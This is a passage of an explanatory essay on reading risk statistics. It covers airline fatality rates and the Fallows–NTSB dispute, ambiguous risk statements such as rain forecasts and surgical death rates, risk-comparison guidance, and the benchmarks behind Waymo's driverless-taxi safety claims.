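The 36.5-fold gap in risk between the remaining countries and the top two groups is too large to be luck. The tie between the top and middle groups is much less certain. In Barnett's figures for 2008–2017, the middle group's risk was about 4.5 times the top group's. Only 153 passengers died in the two groups together in 2018–2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern jet in 2022 and the other 30 in six other accidents. Without the China Eastern crash, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

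A single crash can break this tie, and two later crashes will probably separate the groups again in the next update. A Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 175 passengers, and an Air India jet crashed in India in June 2025, killing 241 people aboard. Both countries are in the middle group, and each crash killed more people than had died in the top and middle groups over the five years.

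Grouping flights by country also hides differences within each group. IATA's fatality risk for African airlines, its version of Barnett's death risk per flight, averaged 4.12 per million flights for turboprops in 2021–2025 and zero for jets. A passenger on a Kenyan jet and one on a small Congolese turboprop are both in Barnett's remaining group, although their risks may be very different. African airlines make only about 550,000 jet flights a year, so by the rule of three, five years without a fatal jet crash are still consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per million flights.

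Worldwide, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Grouping a country's airlines by whether they are on the register would help a passenger choose between two of them, but it would leave most countries with no fatal crashes in either group.

### Whether 2025 was the start of a worse trend

IATA reports that deaths aboard airliners rose 61%, from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. Neither change is good evidence of a trend.

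The Air India crash and the collision near Washington together made up 77% of the deaths in 2025. Without the Air India crash, 153 people would have died, fewer than in 2024. But a fair comparison also removes the worst crash from 2024, and without Jeju Air that year had fewer than 70 deaths. 2025 still looks worse, but totals like these depend heavily on which aircraft happened to crash. The Hill's *Is it still safe to fly in the US?*, an opinion article, points out that the Washington collision could have killed two or three times as many people if the jet had been larger.

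Fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight. At the ten-year average of seven a year, eight or more would occur in about 40% of years. The year 2023 was unusual because it had only one fatal accident, which would happen in less than 1% of years at that average. Measuring the trend from 2023 shows an alarming rise, mostly because that year's count was so low.

The fall in the accident rate is no more reliable. Chance could easily move a count of about 50 accidents by ten in either direction, and the count fell only from 54 to 51. The fall in the rate also depends on a revision to the 2024 figure, which IATA (2025) first put at 1.13, based on 46 accidents, and raised to 1.42 a year later after changing its criteria and receiving better information. The 2025 rate is 17% higher than the original 2024 figure. The revised figure is the right one to use because IATA applied the same criteria to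 2025, but the 2025 figure may also grow as late reports arrive.

Ten years of IATA's fatality risk, per million flights, give a better view:

| Year | Single year | Five years to date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 2017 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2019 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2021 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 2024 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
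| 2025 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The figure for 2025 was the third highest of the ten, below 2016 and 2021. (IATA's report mistakenly ranks 2025 above 2021.) The five-year average fell until 2019 and has stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 since. That is little improvement, though no sign of a decline in safety, and anyone expecting the risk to keep halving every decade should find it a little disappointing.

The American record is harder to interpret because it has so few crashes. Before the Washington collision, the last major crash of a US airliner was Colgan Air Flight 3407, which killed 50 people on February 12, 2009. US airlines had occasional deaths in between, including one in 2018. In remarks published by the NTSB (2026), its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the collision the country's deadliest aviation disaster since November 2001, when American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing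 260 people aboard and five on the ground.

A run of nearly 16 years without a major crash is long enough to show that flying had become safer. Savage's figures include four years between 2000 and 2009 in which a US airline crash killed at least 45 passengers, excluding hijackings. If such crashes had continued at four per decade, the chance of a 16-year gap would have been about 1 in 600. But by the rule of three, the run was still consistent with a major crash every five or six years, so it did not show that the risk was zero.

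One major crash after a long run without any doesn't show that safety has got worse. If major crashes average one every 16 years, the chance of one in any given year is about 6%, so one can be expected eventually even if safety hasn't changed.

Axios' *Is it safe to fly?* (2025) reassured readers in a different way, by reporting 13 fatal US aviation accidents so far that year, compared with 31 in January and February 2024. The article explains that these counts include private flying, so the fall is almost no evidence about airline safety. The article also compares a count to date with a count for two full months.

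Two fatal airliner accidents at US airports in 2026 would barely affect the usual figures for passengers. AirlineRatings' *US aviation safety under scrutiny* reports that in March, an Air Canada Express regional jet landing at LaGuardia in New York hit a fire truck, killing both pilots. The airline is foreign, so US airline statistics would normally exclude the accident. Carter's (2026) *NTSB chief details 'utter devastation' in deadly Amazon Air crash at Miami* reports that in September, an Amazon Air jet left the airport in Miami, hitting a van inside the fence and an SUV outside it. Amazon Air carries cargo, so passenger death rates also exclude this crash.

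### The dispute between Fallows and the NTSB

The journalist James Fallows argued in the *New York Times Magazine* on November 12, 2026 that the foundations of America's air safety record "may be cracking". He wanted to alarm readers into pressing the country's leaders to protect it. The NTSB replied the same day that the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies". According to Daleo, the agency called aviation "incredibly safe" and said that Fallows had distorted its remarks. It also objected to his account of its role in the 1,500-hour experience rule for airline pilots, an implication that pilots had been negligent in the Washington collision, and his criticism of the Trump administration.

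The two sides disagree less about present risk than this exchange suggests. In an earlier post, *Pay Attention to What Happened in Newark*, Fallows (2025) told readers not to worry about flying the next day, but to worry that the "Golden Age" of very safe flying might be ending. David Grizzle, who once ran air traffic control for the FAA, similarly told NPR (2025) that he would fly anywhere with his grandchildren, but that the margin of safety was narrower than it had been ten years before.

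The NTSB has also given Fallows some of his best evidence. In NTSB's *Federal Aviation Administration Safety Summit* (2023), Homendy complained that nobody had acted on seven recommendations about runway collisions, one of them 23 years old. In 2026 she described the Washington collision as the result of underlying systemic failures, and that summer the NTSB urged Congress to finish a bill to prevent another. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September the NTSB judged the FAA's responses unacceptable for 11 of the 33 recommendations it had made after the collision. An agency can believe without contradiction that flying is very safe and that the FAA is too slow to fix known hazards, but it is then awkward for that agency to object when a journalist combines the two claims.

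Crash statistics can't settle whether safeguards are weakening. Suppose that US airlines have had one major crash every 16 years on average, and that the true rate now rises. The Poisson model gives the chance that nobody would see a crash:

| New rate of major crashes | No crash in 2 years | No crash in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88% | 73% |
| Doubled | 78% | 54% |
| Ten times as high | 29% | 4% |

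Five years without a crash would be good evidence against a tenfold increase in risk, but almost none against a doubling. Two years without a crash wouldn't be surprising even after a tenfold increase. So a low death rate supports the NTSB's statement that flying is safe, but it is weak evidence against Fallows's warning. According to Daleo, NTSB and FAA data show that accident rates and deaths in civil aviation have generally fallen or held steady in recent years. This is even weaker evidence against the warning, because civil aviation is mostly private flying.

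A rare crash can have systemic causes, so IATA reads too much into the scarcity of crashes when it attributes the risk to rare, severe events "rather than systemic operational failures". Near Washington's Reagan National Airport, NTSB investigators counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but no one died in such a collision there during that period.

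Close calls of that kind are a better test of Fallows's case than crashes, because there are enough of them to show a change within a year or two. The type of close call matters, since the total number of accidents and incidents is a poor guide to the risk of death. If the severity of runway incursions has held steady or fallen, as Daleo reports, that is stronger evidence against Fallows's case than the crash record. The repeated near-collisions on one helicopter route that was never changed support his case.

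Fallows's argument has a weakness too, because it can't be tested as it stands. He quotes a friend who compares predicting the next big crash to predicting the next big earthquake, because people know where the fault lines are but not when they will slip. That fits how the Washington hazard built up, but it would fit a quiet decade just as well. Testing the warning requires measures that could support or contradict it, such as the number of controllers on duty, the rate of serious close calls per million landings, and how long safety recommendations stay open.

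The disagreement makes little practical difference to a passenger. Even at five times its 2018–2022 level, the risk in Barnett and Reig Torra's top group, which includes the United States, would be about one death per 16 million boardings, still lower than the worldwide risk in those years. A regulator relying on crashes to confirm such an increase would probably have to wait for several.

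## Public risk statements that leave the comparison group unstated

An accurate rate can still mislead people who don't know which group it describes. This can happen when news totals pool all aircraft, or when someone gives a percentage for a single patient, day or journey without saying what it is a percentage of. Listeners need a group to make sense of the number, so they assume one, often without noticing that others have assumed a different one.

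A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem such as impotence. He meant that three to five of every ten patients who took it would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters, which would mean that every patient had trouble regularly. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) tell this story in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* and report that patients seemed more at ease once he told them how many of every ten patients would have a problem. He asked how they had understood the percentage only after he made this change.

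### What a 30% chance of rain means

In autumn 2002 the same researchers asked 750 people in five cities to imagine a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. People chose the best and the worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or, as meteorologists mean it, rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular answer |
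|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only online | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two thirds of New Yorkers said the percentage referred to days, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in each European city. Europeans most often picked days as the worst answer, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When people answered in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

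People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct interpretation, days (a correlation of 0.2). Some official explanations even gave the wrong interpretation. The Dutch weather service's website described a 30–70% chance of rain as "possible" and also as rain "in some places".

The confusion about rain forecasts probably had little effect on whether people took umbrellas. When asked how high the chance of rain had to be before they took one on an hour's errand, people who thought the percentage referred to days said 56% on average, those who thought it referred to time said 54%, and those who thought it referred to region said 51%. The misunderstanding about Prozac mattered more because it changed what patients expected to happen to them.

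The region answer is also closer to correct than it looks. The US National Weather Service defines the figure as the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. A forecaster who is certain that showers will cover 30% of the area, but doesn't know where, should give every point a 30% chance. A storm with a 30% chance of soaking the whole area gets the same figure, although it may not rain anywhere.

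Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest telling the public that at least a trace of rain follows three out of every ten such forecasts. That rules out the time reading but leaves out where the rain has to fall. In 1980, Murphy and colleagues found that 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, were confused mainly about place. The correct answer, a 30% chance at any particular point, was chosen by 39%, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area and 3% chose the time reading. The two studies worded their answer choices differently, which may explain part of the difference, so neither gives a reliable figure for how many people misunderstand forecasts. A good explanation would specify both the days and the place.

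Americans still make the mistakes that were common in Europe. The psychologist Susan Joslyn says in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) that many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

### Three death rates for one operation

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has "a 2% risk of death". The surgeon could have quoted any of three correct rates.

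| Group | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| This hospital | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| This surgeon | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The national rate shows how dangerous the operation is for the average person who has it, which helps a fairly typical patient decide whether to have it. The hospital's rate also reflects its nursing and infection control, which the patient will depend on. The surgeon's rate is very uncertain, although it seems the most personal, because one death in 100 operations is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

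All three rates also depend on who the patients were. Suppose healthy patients die at a rate of 1% and frail patients at 5%, whichever surgeon or hospital treats them. If a quarter of patients nationally are frail, the national rate is 2%. If half of this hospital's patients are frail, its rate is 3%. If the surgeon operates only on healthy patients, the surgeon's rate is 1%. The care is equally good everywhere, so a patient who avoided the hospital because of its 3% rate would be no safer.

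The patient's own risk in this example is either 1% or 5%, so the most useful question is how people in the same condition fare. The next question is whether the hospital and the surgeon do better or worse than expected for the patients they treat. The patient should also ask whether "death" means death on the operating table, within 30 days or within a year.

### Reassurance by comparison

Nervous passengers often hear that flying is safer than the drive to the airport. This is now true for most trips on US airlines, but "flying" could also mean a two-hour ride in a friend's Cessna, for which the claim is badly wrong. That ride has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of a fatal accident, while a 20-mile drive carries roughly a 1 in 9 million risk of death.

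The saying also compares the flight with a drive that is part of the same journey, so it can't help anyone choose between flying and driving.

Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) discussed this kind of reassurance in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for chemical plant managers who had to explain risks to their neighbours. Its section *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how acceptable the public is likely to find them. The table adds examples from travel.

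| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example from travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, against an official standard, or as others estimate it | Airline deaths per boarding now and 20 years ago |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | Flying to Denver or driving there |
| 3 | The average against the peak, or one cause against all causes of the same harm | Driving on an average night and on New Year's Eve |
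| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or against another specific cause of the same harm | Deaths that child seats would prevent and what the seats cost |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | An airline flight and a cigarette |

The manual's classic example of a fifth-rank comparison is telling people at a public meeting that a chemical is less dangerous than their drive there. This comparison seems to imply that anyone who drives has lost the right to object to the chemical. The saying that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight has the same form, though it is less insulting because passengers choose to fly. Comparing the flight with a drive to the destination moves it up to the second rank. For second-rank comparisons, the manual warns against omitting safer alternatives, so an airline that compares itself only with cars should also mention the train if there is one.

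The manual's writers based the ranking on their own experience. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's sample statements, and their judgments did not correlate with the ranking. According to Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, this was true of all seven measures of acceptability in the study, which was then still the only published test of the ranking.

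Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), who include two of the manual's three writers, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*. They were surprised that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well, and conceded that criticism of such comparisons might have been misplaced. But they pointed out that people had judged the statements for a calm meeting, not an angry one. The sample comparison of unrelated risks also came with a disclaimer that it was meant only to put the risk in context, whereas many real ones imply that people should accept the risk.

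In their own experiment, Slovic and colleagues asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. Every juror learned that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 per million. Some also saw a table with much larger risks, such as 170 per million for a daily diet drink with saccharin and 11 per million for a daily helping of peanut butter. The jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict.

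| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk, the comparisons and a critique of them | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons reassured people only until an opposing expert criticised them. The groups were small, and the verdicts in the first two differed by six or seven jurors, so the change in risk ratings is the stronger evidence. The table of comparisons also put the risk from chest X-rays at 41 deaths per million without giving the number of X-rays, and it compared three years at school with 20 years of smoking and a lifetime of diet drinks.

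The manual's full ranking therefore has little support, but its caution about the lowest-ranked comparisons may still be good advice for a speaker who expects opposition. In a later note on the manual, Sandman similarly accepts that research has not confirmed all of the "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but stands by the advice on the worst comparisons.

### Choice, control and dread

A deeper objection is that some risks are too different to compare. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. Slovic and colleagues likewise hold that whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than the expected number of deaths. The 1988 manual lists other things people care about, including dread, control, familiarity and whether many people could die at once. On this view, parents who drive every day can refuse a far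 smaller risk from asbestos at their children's school without being inconsistent, because they chose to drive and their children didn't choose the asbestos.

The small size of a risk does not by itself show that people should accept it. Sandman (1993) writes in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* that acceptability "is not a technical question". But how much harm a risk does is a separate question, and parents' dread of asbestos does not affect whether the estimate of 0.23 deaths per million is correct.

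In the mock trial, the opposing expert's critique mixed the two questions. The expert argued that repair work could release far more asbestos than the average reading showed, which would make the estimate too low, and that children had no choice about attending, which affects only whether the risk is acceptable. The jurors' ratings went back up after they read both arguments, so the experiment can't show whether they had come to think the danger was larger or just less tolerable.

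Control is a partial exception because it can change the harm as well as people's feelings about it. A driver can stay sober, slow down or cancel the trip. Careful drivers have a lower risk than average, so a comparison for them should use their own rate if one exists. A passenger in the back seat, however, has no more control than a passenger on an airliner.

Someone who is terrified of flying may reasonably accept the extra risk of a long drive to avoid hours of fear, but they still need to know how large that extra risk is.

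### Which human drivers a driverless taxi is safer than

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. By its estimate, human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles over the same distance, so its cars had 82% fewer. The meaning of the 82% depends on which human drivers the company used as a benchmark and which roads they drove on.

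Location makes a large difference to the comparison. Waymo takes crashes and mileage from state records for the areas where its cars operate, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing the whole fleet with San Francisco's drivers would raise Waymo's advantage to 90%, and comparing it with Phoenix's would lower it to 66%. The benchmark also covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little.

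Companies with driverless cars must report even minor crashes, while people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. However, Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and its cars had 82% fewer of those, so differences in reporting can't explain most of the gap.

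The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

An outside check found a smaller advantage for crashes overall and almost the same advantage for injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge from each description whether an ordinary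 driver would have reported the crash. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and allowing for chance in a count of that size, the true figure for the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

The IIHS result for San Francisco was much weaker, at 35% fewer crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. If the city's drivers report few minor crashes, the recorded human crash rate there is too low. That would also help explain why Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes, since people report those more reliably.

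IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other driverless cars because their operators don't publish mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't measure how often the cars crash. Such a mix can easily be misread. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end collisions make up almost half of its cars' injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. But per mile, its cars are in 48% fewer rear-end collisions that injure someone than expected from human drivers. The share is high because other types of injury crash fell even more.

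### What the critics dispute

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected objections from several researchers before the IIHS study came out. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased analysis, and that it was unfair to compare slow city driving with human driving in general. The IIHS study partly addresses the first objection, although it relies on Waymo's mileage. It addresses much of the second by excluding freeways and matching locations. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so the benchmark still can't match the time of day, which matters because late-night driving is more dangerous.

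Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, but the injury figures also count pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, so the empty miles can explain only part of Waymo's advantage. They matter more to a passenger, who needs to know how many passengers are injured per mile driven with someone aboard, whereas the 82% figure covers injuries to anyone on all miles.

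Koopman also wanted companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since an update could make the cars more dangerous. Counting only the miles since the last major update would better match the risk of a future ride, but would leave far fewer miles of evidence. Judging one airline by its own crashes has the same problem.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, objects that he often wrote about "robotaxis" in general when most of the evidence concerned one company. It compares this to using crashes of small private planes to cast doubt on the safety of a Boeing 737. The writer discloses being married to a Google employee, but the criticism is fair. A city deciding whether to admit Waymo needs Waymo's record, but it can't use that record to judge another company that has driven few miles.

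The dispute over deaths depends on how one counts them. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, neither of which was clearly the cars' fault.

| Method | Waymo | US drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes against all US deaths | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, for both | 1 per 64 million miles | 1 per 56 million miles |
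| Deaths divided among the vehicles involved, for both | 1 per 270 million miles | 1 per 80 million miles |

The first row shows the comparison in Zipper's article, where Waymo looks worse than human drivers only because the two columns use different measures. The other rows use the same measure for both, but two crashes are far too few to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will require about 2 billion miles of driving, and Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

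A benchmark of all local drivers, even a perfectly matched one, doesn't suit every decision. Waymo uses this benchmark to measure how its cars affect current road safety, which is what a city needs to know. But it includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person choosing between driving and a robotaxi should expect a smaller advantage from the robotaxi. Nobody knows how much smaller, because no public records show how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

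Someone about to hail a cab would want a comparison with professional drivers. Miller (2026) quotes and rejects a report by the group Impact NYC, which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Waymo's published miles come from five areas outside New York, so the report probably compared driving in different cities. Those miles also include only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the higher rate must depend on very few cases or on a broader definition of such crashes.

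Zipper also warns that robotaxis are likely to increase total driving, so deaths could rise even if each mile is safer. Waymo answers that driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates the increase needed. If each mile has 82% fewer injury crashes, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. This calculation assumes that every ride replaces a car journey. The Argument accepts that robotaxis are more dangerous than trains, so a passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi takes on more risk.
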